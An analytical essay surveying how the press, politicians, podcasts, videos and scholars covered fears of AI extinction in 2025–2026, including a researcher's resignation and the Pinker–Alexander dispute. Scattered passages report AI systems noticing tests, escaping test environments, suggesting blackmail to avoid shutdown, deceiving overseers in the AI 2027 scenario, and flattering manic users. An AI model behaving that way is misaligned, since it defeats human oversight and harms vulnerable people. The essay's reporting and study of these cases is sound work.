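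Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of extinction above 10%. Then Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) observes that Amodei went on to publish a plan to keep building, and concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

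Politicians responded quickly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. More than 20 members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk dismissed the affair as a psy-op.

The posts had about 115 million views on X by the evening of 9 September, 169 million by the 13th and 173 million by the 25th, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Coverage spread well beyond technology reporters. The British magazine UnHerd published *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) on 10 September, and a week later *Meet Jacob Coxon* (Free Press Journal, 2026) introduced him to Indian readers.

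Coxon, whose warning was the most widely read yet, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop* for Axios, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said that models can now detect when researchers are testing them, which used to be science fiction and had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In CBS News's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he volunteered that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, a comparison Rationalists had spent years asking journalists to drop.

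Some headlines overstated what he had said. Fortune's described a researcher alarmed at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", though he had split those years between two companies. Axios called him a whistleblower, a word that suggests hidden misconduct, but in the interview he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His posts expressed an opinion that was common among his colleagues and that most of them had never hidden.

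*研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, mistranslates Coxon's warning. He said that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, but the article gives the end of the century. A reader of the Chinese version could agree with the warning and feel no urgency, much like the students in Budapest who expected the worst in 100 years or more.

### Whether it mattered that the warning came from staff

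Coxon's central claim was roughly what Yudkowsky had argued for two decades, but in the first days reporters treated Coxon differently. This may suggest that the public will accept a claim from an engineer that it laughs at when a Rationalist makes it. The Associated Press described Coxon's job, his former employers and the staff who agreed with him. Marshall's column and Metz's articles examine the Rationalists' beliefs and friends before turning to their argument.

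Being on the staff can't be the whole explanation. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on alignment, also resigned over safety and posted about it in May 2024, but by paddo's count Coxon's thread drew 28 times as many views as his. Leike wrote that safety work was being neglected, while Coxon wrote that everyone might die. The timing was also different. In the summer before Coxon left, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. People who had just read about that may have been ready to listen to almost anyone.

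Staff who own shares in their companies are also easily suspected of warning about catastrophe to advertise them. The Associated Press reported the sceptics' view that such talk makes the products seem all-powerful. Hardly anybody accuses Yudkowsky, who wants the companies shut down, of advertising for them. Giving up his equity was probably the most persuasive thing Coxon did, because readers could understand that loss without knowing any computer science.

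For about a week, Coxon appeared to be separate from the Rationalists. On 15 September, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel challenged that account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel claims that Coxon belonged to an organised group of believers before he joined either company, rather than being a programmer frightened by his own work, and that this network helped him publicise his exit. Goertzel grants that the fear seems heartfelt.

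If he is right about the timing, Coxon's case is weaker evidence that working at an AI company makes people worry about AI, because people who already worry may be the ones who apply. That would not undermine what Coxon reported from inside, such as models noticing when they are being tested, or explain why Hubinger and Amodei agreed with him.

The next day, the software engineer Ian Duncan took the same approach at greater length in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Duncan (2026) supposes that readers newly worried about AI are probably reacting to a resignation letter, then recounts 25 years of Rationalist history, including the abuse and the violence at its edges. Huxiu published the essay in Chinese two days later. Its recommendations are more moderate than its title, and Coxon would presumably not object to them. Duncan argues that the public needs compulsory declarations of interest, independent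 replication and outside supervision because the people who assess AI systems and the people who build them move in the same small circle.

### "Doomer" as a political label

People who fear extinction from AI have had trouble keeping a name for their cause. According to the essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, posted on LessWrong, they first called their work "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller worries took up the term. The same thing happened to "AI alignment", and Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism". "Doomer" became the common name instead. The essay uses it as an ordinary description, but most people who say it mean it unkindly. Coxon told Mills that the word "doom" was "kind of silly" when serious leaders of the industry were on record as expecting that extinction was possible.

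After Coxon resigned, the word turned up constantly in political attacks. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston collected over 10,000 posts on X and sorted those from several dozen hostile accounts into nine lines of attack. Some accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine had existed before, and each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation and the publication of an essay by Amodei calling for companies to pace their progress.

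The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston argues that much of this was a campaign by people close to the AI industry, and he names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups including Leading the Future. He is on the safety side and concedes that it is well funded too. In his data, the accounts he picked became more hostile at the same moment. This doesn't show that anyone coordinated them, because the people behind them had all just read the same news and he chose the accounts for pushing this message. He also found critics with no known ties to industry and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as hype.

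The label "doomer" has a political effect that an argument couldn't have. A senator can want safety tests for new models without believing that extinction is likely, but once opponents call the tests a doomer policy, she has to explain that she isn't a doomer.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The longest argument of the autumn was between Alexander and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for books on human progress. Both admire reason and, for the most part, each other. They had already taken opposite sides in an exchange about language models in 2022. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, while Alexander was more impressed by its abilities.

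On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, writing that he had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs and the psychology of dominance. He called Alexander brilliant and apologised for any offence, but repeated that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which a machine built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

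Pinker's first argument was that Rationalists treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In his view, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so however clever it is, it has to wait for the results.

Alexander (2026) answered Pinker on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent again, until at some point they pass humans. His argument relies only on this ordinary sense of intelligence. Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and better forecasts, often without special training in either, and researchers have found a similar general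 factor in rats and primates. He also pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models of the day would improve much, and that each time they did.

Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. By the time he wrote, an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and it was hard to argue that progress would soon stop short of human ability. But he defended only the first step of the loss-of-control argument. Pinker could drop his doubts about how capable machines will become and still ask why a capable one would want to kill anyone.

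Alexander and Pinker disagreed just as sharply about Pinker's conduct. Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male and that those with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted. Pinker was puzzled, and wrote that he had never insulted Alexander and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander was not satisfied. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and said he had wanted a debate so that he could read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

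Pinker's distinction is sound, but he hasn't always kept to it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes him saying that people who discuss AI as an existential threat share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the Rationalist and effective altruist communities, which had "jumped the shark". He names no individual and makes a real criticism, that they stack one dubious assumption on another, but he is also judging a group of people that includes Alexander.

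Pinker published his full answer to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. It runs to some fifty pages and takes its first heading, "Really?", from Alexander. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and elsewhere in the essay he calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points". He also points out that 2027, the year the scenario's forecasters had thought most likely, was six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later and that Alexander himself had given none.

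The scholar Hollis Robbins, judging the contest in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, gave that phrase a point. Robbins (2026) writes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Yudkowsky, who wants a ban, would have found both men too relaxed.

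## Podcasts, online video and documentaries

A podcast has room for the argument that AI might kill everyone, whereas a newspaper article seldom has room for more than the claim and the names of the people who make it. In spring 2023, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why AI Will Kill Us*. For four hours, Patel tried to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky argued that he was wrong. That is long enough to go through every step of the loss-of-control argument and return to the ones that failed to convince.

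The day before the recording, *Time* had published Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium on training more powerful AI. He told Patel he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry might like it. In September 2025 he and Soares began promoting their book to that wider audience. Harris's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a conversation with both of them, came out on 16 September. By early November one or the other had also talked to Ezra Klein of the New York Times and to Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), and had appeared on at least two more shows.

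A host can also stand in for listeners who know nothing about the subject. Julia Longoria, who made the series *Good Robot* for Vox, calls herself a "normie" and admits she had been ignoring AI because it felt overwhelming. The TED AI Show reran her first episode as *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). In it, she presses Rationalists to say how an AI could actually kill people, and she tells her audience that they keep answering with thought experiments.

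Hosts rarely correct a guest, though. For The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), the journalist Andy Mills interviewed Soares and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company called Conjecture. One of them said experts were arguing about whether the chance of AI killing everyone was more like 95% or 10%. Mills next asked what lawmakers should do, without mentioning the many AI researchers who put the chance below 10%. *Good Robot* credits a fact-checker, but Longoria still wrongly describes Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered help in old versions of Microsoft Office, as an early spellchecker trained on the dictionary.

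### How hosts introduce the Rationalists

These episodes show how differently hosts present the same people, but there are too few of them to show what a typical podcast about AI is like.

Longoria met the Rationalists at LessOnline, a Bay Area gathering for the community's bloggers and readers, which reminded her of a college reunion crossed with a costume party. People there asked one another for their p(doom), and Yudkowsky wore a sparkly gold top hat all weekend. She mentions the polyamory and says some critics call the community a sex cult. Her main guide is her Vox colleague Kelsey Piper, who found LessWrong at 15 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and now lives with people whose posts she read there. Piper reduces Yudkowsky's message to two claims: people can build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps soon, and getting it right is extraordinarily difficult. By the show's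 account, Altman and Musk believed the first claim, missed the second and founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky tells Longoria that he did not get what he wanted.

*The Last Invention* begins with the Extropians, some of whom wore tags showing that they had arranged to have their heads frozen. It then retells Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI, and both guests, Leahy and Soares, tell similar stories about themselves. Leahy compares his enthusiasm from ages 16 to 19 to an "emo phase", and Soares still wants more nuclear power and supersonic airliners. These accounts give little support to the idea that people fear AI because they dislike technology.

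Two journalists have introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose team published *AI 2027*, quite differently. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Brooke Borel presented him as "our so-called AI Doomer", one of two experts with opposing views. Six months later, the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) introduced him as an AI researcher with a dramatic forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, an episode of his New York Times podcast. Douthat said that reading the forecast had given him about two hours of dark thoughts, although the episode's title sounds mocking.

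The least friendly introduction to the Rationalists is *The Zizians* (2025), a rerun from Behind the Bastards, a comic history podcast about terrible people. It covers a small group linked to the shooting of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Death Cult". The episode traces the group to the Bay Area Rationalists, whom it portrays as obsessed with AI risk and game theory, and describes how some members drew violent conclusions from these ideas. The violence is a fair subject for a podcast, but someone who knows the Rationalists only from this show will have heard their fear of AI catastrophe described as something that drove people mad, and won't have heard anyone defend it.

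### Science fiction in the studio

Douthat opened by asking when Skynet would be fully operational. Later, when Kokotajlo said the machines in his scenario kill all the humans, Douthat said there had been some films about this. He was glad that the scenario didn't keep people alive as batteries, as *The Matrix* does. Kokotajlo laughed and carried on without a disclaimer about the films, which is close to what skluug recommends. Douthat's questions did not become less serious.

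The guests on *The Last Invention* were more careful. One expected the end to be "quite pathetic" and almost boring, rather than a showdown between humanity and the Terminators. News would become harder to trust and politics harder to follow. Companies and governments would hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals, until "one day we wake up and we're not in control anymore". Because this scenario involves no robots or killing until very late, a listener can recognise its beginning in ordinary life, but it may also sound like a general complaint about the modern world.

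Longoria reports that the Rationalists expect something nobody has imagined yet, rather than a Hollywood Terminator or a galaxy of paperclips. She found this unsatisfying and still couldn't see how ChatGPT, or a Google system that once generated advice to put glue on pizza, would become catastrophic. A comparison from Brian Christian, a writer from outside the community, helped her most. In it, a small girl sweeps the floor and her father praises her, so she tips the dirt back out and sweeps it up again for more praise. The story illustrates the second step of the loss-of-control argument, which the *Terminator* films leave out.

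Douthat had noticed that AI researchers say consciousness doesn't matter and then talk as if it did. He thought a conscious machine would be more likely to develop its own view of its destiny and wipe people out. Kokotajlo distinguished behaviour from inner experience. If consciousness means the ability to reflect on how one might be wrong, he said, companies will train AI systems to have it, because the systems can't do difficult work without it.

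### Objections and replies

People new to the subject often say they would simply turn off a dangerous AI. When Greenberg raised this on Clearer Thinking, Leahy asked him to imagine telling a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown would help it complete the task. Listeners can follow this example of instrumental convergence without knowing any computer science.

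Douthat thought that *AI 2027* moved too quickly. Even if a superintelligence could design a robot plumber, somebody would still need land and parts to build the factories, and he would bet on five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the process to go much faster, because governments afraid of falling behind China would remove regulations. He pointed out that American car factories had switched to making bombers within a couple of years during the Second World War. If Douthat is right, the catastrophe would only be delayed, but the delay could matter a great deal because people would have longer to notice smaller failures and correct them.

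Douthat also asked how much intelligence can achieve. An AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola is impressive, he said, but that doesn't give it control of a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed, and said one has to ask case by case how much power each superhuman skill would bring. In saying so, he conceded that the last step of the argument, in which a capable system succeeds, rests on many separate guesses about factories, weapons and persuasion, which short summaries leave out.

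Mills asked whether his guests worried that they were just the latest in a long line of people announcing that the end was near. One guest replied that some of those people were right. Some people in the Americas presumably expected the Spanish to end their world, and scientists in the 1920s warned that leaded petrol would poison children. When physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, nobody dismissed them as prophets of doom, and they did the calculation. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the warning because of who gives it. But the physicists had equations for the atmosphere, and nobody has comparable ones for a superintelligence, so the guest was giving his judgement when he added that the calculations currently "look grim".

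He and his fellow guest were more persuasive when they cited real events. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", and Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. ChatGPT will advise that a person with signs of mania should get some sleep, but in long conversations it has told such people that they are geniuses and that a conspiracy is suppressing them. Both cases show a gap between what developers want and what they get. They don't show that the gap leads to extinction, but they give listeners something more concrete to consider than a hypothetical paperclip factory.

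Klein pressed the objection that best fits these examples, that today's systems mostly do what people want and developers might keep correcting them as they improve. Yudkowsky answered largely with analogies. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes one about builders who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, without meaning the ants any harm. Supporters who accepted Yudkowsky's claim disagreed about how the interview went. Some thought it nearly ideal for outsiders. Others complained that he hadn't answered Klein's questions and that newcomers would find the case muddled. One was bothered that he had used a teenager's suicidal conversations with a chatbot to make a point about programming, without mentioning that the boy had died.

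In *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), an episode of the general-interest show Modern Wisdom, Yudkowsky rejected the hope that a more intelligent machine would also be kinder. Longoria's doubt was about priorities. She said a hypothetical apocalypse didn't keep her awake, and ended her episode by turning to researchers who think the subject takes money and attention away from present harms. Robert Wright put a similar question to Liron Shapira, a follower of Yudkowsky, in a conversation that NonZero Newsletter (2025) published in October.

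Such direct exchanges are less common than a podcast's promise of "both sides" might suggest. Borel interviewed her two experts separately, so neither could answer the other. *The Last Invention* included no sceptics in its episode on doomers and gave them their own episode three months later. The guide to the series from its producer, Longview, divides the sceptics into those who think AI is a con, those who think current methods can't produce human-level intelligence, and those who expect society to adopt AI slowly.

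People also choose what they listen to, and someone who spends four hours with Yudkowsky was probably curious about him already. Finding out whether an episode changed anyone's mind would require surveying its listeners before and after, which none of these shows seems to have done.

### How *AI 2027* became a video

More people have probably watched *AI 2027* than read it. The scenario begins with AI systems that can do the work of software engineers by early 2027. These systems speed up AI research and then take it over, until one American company contains what Kokotajlo calls a corporation within a corporation, made up entirely of AIs. The story splits in two when the company's human staff find signs that the AIs are deceiving them.

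In one ending, the company chooses an easy fix that only hides the problem. Competition with China gives everyone a reason to hand the AI systems more control, and the systems wait until they no longer have to pretend. According to the passage Pinker quotes, they first cure most diseases and end poverty, then kill people once people are in the way. In the other ending, the company slows down and keeps control. Hardly anybody has a job, and Kokotajlo worries that whoever controls the systems will no longer need the public's cooperation to stay in power.

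Six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo said on Douthat's podcast that his best guess had already moved to 2028. In July 2025 a much larger audience discovered the story through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), which introduced its film, the organisation argued that the broader public should join the conversation about fast AI progress.

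*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the channel's film about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views by December, when its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000. The film cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. Messinger credits the cinematic production, the presenter, Aric Floyd, and the story itself. The BBC World Service's video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and one on a smaller YouTube channel drew eight times that channel's normal audience. An equally polished film by Messinger's team about the MechaHitler episode, a real event, drew less than a third as many views as their first, though it had been out for three months less.

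View counts are weak evidence of what viewers believe. The average viewer of the *AI 2027* film stopped after about ten minutes, less than a third of the way through, so many probably never saw either ending. About 97% of the ratings were positive, but people who dislike a video usually leave without rating it. Messinger admits that her team doesn't have good data on who watches or whether watching changes what they do. When a reader asked what the films were supposed to achieve, the team replied that it had not yet worked out how to measure that.

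Some viewers called the film alarmist, and others found it too credulous about what language models can do. A more specific criticism came from within effective altruism. The dates in *AI 2027* depend heavily on its authors' guesses, and critics of the underlying model say its assumptions largely determine the answer, whatever data go in. A viewer who didn't learn this could easily mistake 2027 for a research finding. The film may also affect people in a way the text doesn't. In a reply to Chana and Aric on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the channel's launch announcement, someone who had already read the scenario said they hadn't felt as emotional about it until they saw the video.

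The film-makers Messinger and Floyd (2026) have since announced, in *New Video*, a film named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because they felt that the first two films had not stated their central message directly or given the whole argument. In July 2026 Kokotajlo recorded an interview about a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize it as a proposal for how the United States and China could agree to slow down, not a prediction that they will.

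### Paying creators to talk about AI

Other organisations pay people who already have an audience. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since launching a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The accelerator's application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society.

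The British nonprofit ControlAI had an obvious reason to pay for help, as the figures from the Inquirer and Messinger show.

| Video | Who made or paid for it | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Film of *AI 2027* | 80,000 Hours | Over 10 million by March 2026 |
| A chatbot's willingness to "murder" | Drew Spartz's channel, Species | 10 million |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | A feature documentary | 5.8 million |
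| Film about MechaHitler | 80,000 Hours | Over 3 million by March 2026 |
| Episode of *SciShow* | Hank Green's science channel; ControlAI sponsored it | 1.8 million |
| One YouTube collaboration | ControlAI paid a creator | 1.6 million |
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 | ControlAI | Just over 8,000 |

Many of these creators avoid the most dire forecasts. Some explain how researchers measure AI's progress or describe existing systems behaving unexpectedly, and some mostly post about other subjects. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, talks mainly about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% women. Green took ControlAI's money for his science channel but told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Counting every view of a sponsored video as a person who heard the extinction argument would therefore give far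 too high a total.

Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, did poorly at first. After he found a more alarming detail in the company's paper and replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, the video became popular. He has since moved from industry news towards stories about how an AI might take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

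David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. Political groups with money from Meta and OpenAI accuse the same people of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which took early investment from two of AI safety's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The charge of manufactured alarm is partly right, because AI safety organisations do pay for attention and creators can make the message more frightening, as Spartz's title does. But a paid message can still be sincere, and the political groups making the accusation also pay to spread their own messages.

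ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, answers that the public has a "massive awareness gap" and gets much of its information from creators, so the warning has to go through them. The Future of Life Institute's spokesman, Ben Cumming, points to Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who signed a declaration calling for people to stay in charge of AI. Their signatures show that support for limits on AI extends well beyond one set of donors, though not that either man shares the donors' fear of extinction. Moskovitz's foundation declined to comment on the charge, and Tallinn didn't respond. Kokotajlo denies that AI safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, though he thinks many of them are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

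Critics have also blamed the campaign for violence. In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A blog in the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Longview's reporters had interviewed the suspect months earlier, after he wrote online about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", apparently a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of shooting a health insurance executive. In the interview, which they released in April, he explained how he came to believe that humanity would survive only if somebody stopped AI. His account is evidence about one man's beliefs and can't show how sponsored videos affect the millions of viewers who don't become violent.

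### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will inherit. According to Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc*, a review for parents, the first people he interviews tell him that superintelligent AI will have no use for humans and that extinction will soon follow. He then looks for more hopeful people. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the half-laugh, half-gasp at the Sundance premiere when Altman says in the film that he isn't scared and has a child on the way.

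Reviewers mostly liked *The AI Doc*. The critics' consensus on Rotten Tomatoes calls it a balanced inquiry, and Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, hoped it would get people talking about AI more often. The Verge's critic, Pulliam-Moore (2026), disagreed in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, and thought that Roher had too much access to powerful people and had not thought hard enough about what they told him. This criticism also fits the hype frame, but it blames the people warning about AI as much as the people selling it.

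Shave, in *The AI Doc*, called the film an "anxious shrug" that would grip casual viewers but tell people who follow the subject little they didn't already know. Reed (2026), who reviewed the film favourably in *SXSW Review*, began his list of dangers with AI systems "developing consciousness and eradicating us", which is much closer to Skynet than to anything Yudkowsky predicts. His newer fears were algorithms that act too quickly for anyone to stop them and a slow loss of people's ability to think critically.

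## Studies of the community and the comparison with religion

Cade Metz called the Rationalists' world a "techno-religion", and the podcast Behind the Bastards called the Zizians a "Death Cult". These are different accusations. The comparison with religion is about ideas, such as the end of the world and a being far wiser than people, while the word "cult" is about how a group treats its members. Many churches expect the end of the world and treat their members well, and a door-to-door vitamin company can take over its sales staff's lives without any theology.

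People also disagree about what a cult is. Reason's *Cult Country* (2021) describes one definition that includes pyramid schemes and psychotherapy groups, and another, which some sociologists prefer, that requires a living charismatic leader. By the second definition, Scientology arguably stopped being a cult years ago. Spencer Greenberg guesses on Clearer Thinking that people have five to ten traits in mind and start calling a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. He thinks the Rationalists obviously have one of these traits, strong beliefs that most people around them don't share, but so do vegans.

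### Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the academic case for the comparison before most people had heard of LessWrong. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies for living in it as three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. He found all three in popular science books, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In these books, people escape their slow-learning, mortal bodies by uploading their minds into machines and living forever in cyberspace, and the dead return as simulations.

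The parallels are close, and Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". It is harder to show that he and Moravec got these ideas from Christianity, since people who do not want to die could come up with the idea of immortality on their own. Geraci supports his explanation by comparing the United States with Japan, where he thinks Buddhist and Shinto traditions have made people more welcoming to robots, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

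Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, tried to find out how far the ideas had spread. He advertised a survey on robots.net and elsewhere, and 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of the books. They were probably keener than most, and people who read Kurzweil don't necessarily believe him. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec used to work, many people told him they had never discussed these claims.

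A bigger problem for critics who cite this work against the Rationalists is that Geraci was writing about optimists. Moravec and Kurzweil thought that superintelligent machines were inevitable and would be wonderful, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they would kill everyone. The two outlooks are still related. Yudkowsky started out among the Extropians, and many Rationalists still expect something close to utopia if somebody solves the alignment problem. "Apocalyptic AI" therefore describes what Yudkowsky believed as a teenager better than it describes the warning that made him famous.

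Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, draws on Geraci and extends the comparison with religion to doomers. Thelot calls the superintelligence they fear "a quasi-magical entity" that outsmarts everyone and then destroys them. Many sceptics have the same objection to the last step of the loss-of-control argument, where enough intelligence seems to achieve almost anything. The objection doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, and Douthat and Pinker raised it without mentioning religion.

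### Singler on hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the Rationalists more directly. She works on how people use religious ideas to make sense of AI, the subject of her interview in Farsight's *Deus in Machina*. On LessWrong she mostly read without posting. She compared the forum with a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where she joined the discussions, and with Twitter reactions to videos of robots.

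At the conference, 50 or 60 people, mostly young men, talked about using technology to end suffering and death. Singler calls this existential hope. She told some of them that their search for the ultimate good sounded rather like talk about God, and they strongly denied it. On Twitter, people responded to a leaping robot with jokes about Skynet. LessWrong users discussed AI in long philosophical arguments, but Singler found fear there too, which she calls existential despair.

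Her main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. Roko argued that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, would have reason to punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. By this logic, anyone who read the argument was in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills people who look at it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and the ban helped make the thought experiment famous.

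Some users pointed out the religious parallel. One said he had heard this in Sunday school, and others brought up Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. The episode shows that Rationalists could frighten themselves with something much like hell, and that their founder could close a discussion. It is poor evidence of what they generally believe, because it was one thread, many readers rejected the argument, and Roko's reasoning implies that people should help build a superintelligence, the opposite of what Yudkowsky now asks of them.

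Singler explains anxiety about AI as a reaction to "mind out of place", the unease people feel when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. She adapts the phrase from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as matter out of place. Her explanation seems to fit the reactions to the robot videos well. It is less convincing for the loss-of-control argument, which doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind in any interesting sense.

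*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) describes AI research itself as a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world, because human-level AI always seems to be in the future. That description applies to the companies building AI at least as much as to people who fear it, and it becomes less accurate as AI improves. Geraci describes a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in which almost all the contributors thought that a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. AI has improved a great deal since then, and such gradual progress is not much like a religious second coming.

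### TESCREAL and the culture of AI safety

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres are the best-known critics of the family of ideas that includes Rationalism. In 2023 they proposed calling it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect and welcome a sudden leap to superintelligence, and cosmists want humanity and its machines to spread through space.

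Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They trace the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task, to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people who want to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

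They use the history of ideas, following people, texts and money from one movement to the next. Many of the connections are not in doubt. Yudkowsky, for example, has belonged to several of the seven movements. But shared origins don't by themselves establish shared values. Eugenicists also helped to found statistics, and tracing that history can't show what statisticians think today, or how many Rationalists hold discriminatory views.

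*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says the paper is about how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. So the paper's main targets are the people building AGI. Yudkowsky was one of them at first, but hardly is now that he wants a worldwide halt. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build an all-knowing system and work on defined tasks that they can make safe, and someone at MIRI could agree with most of that.

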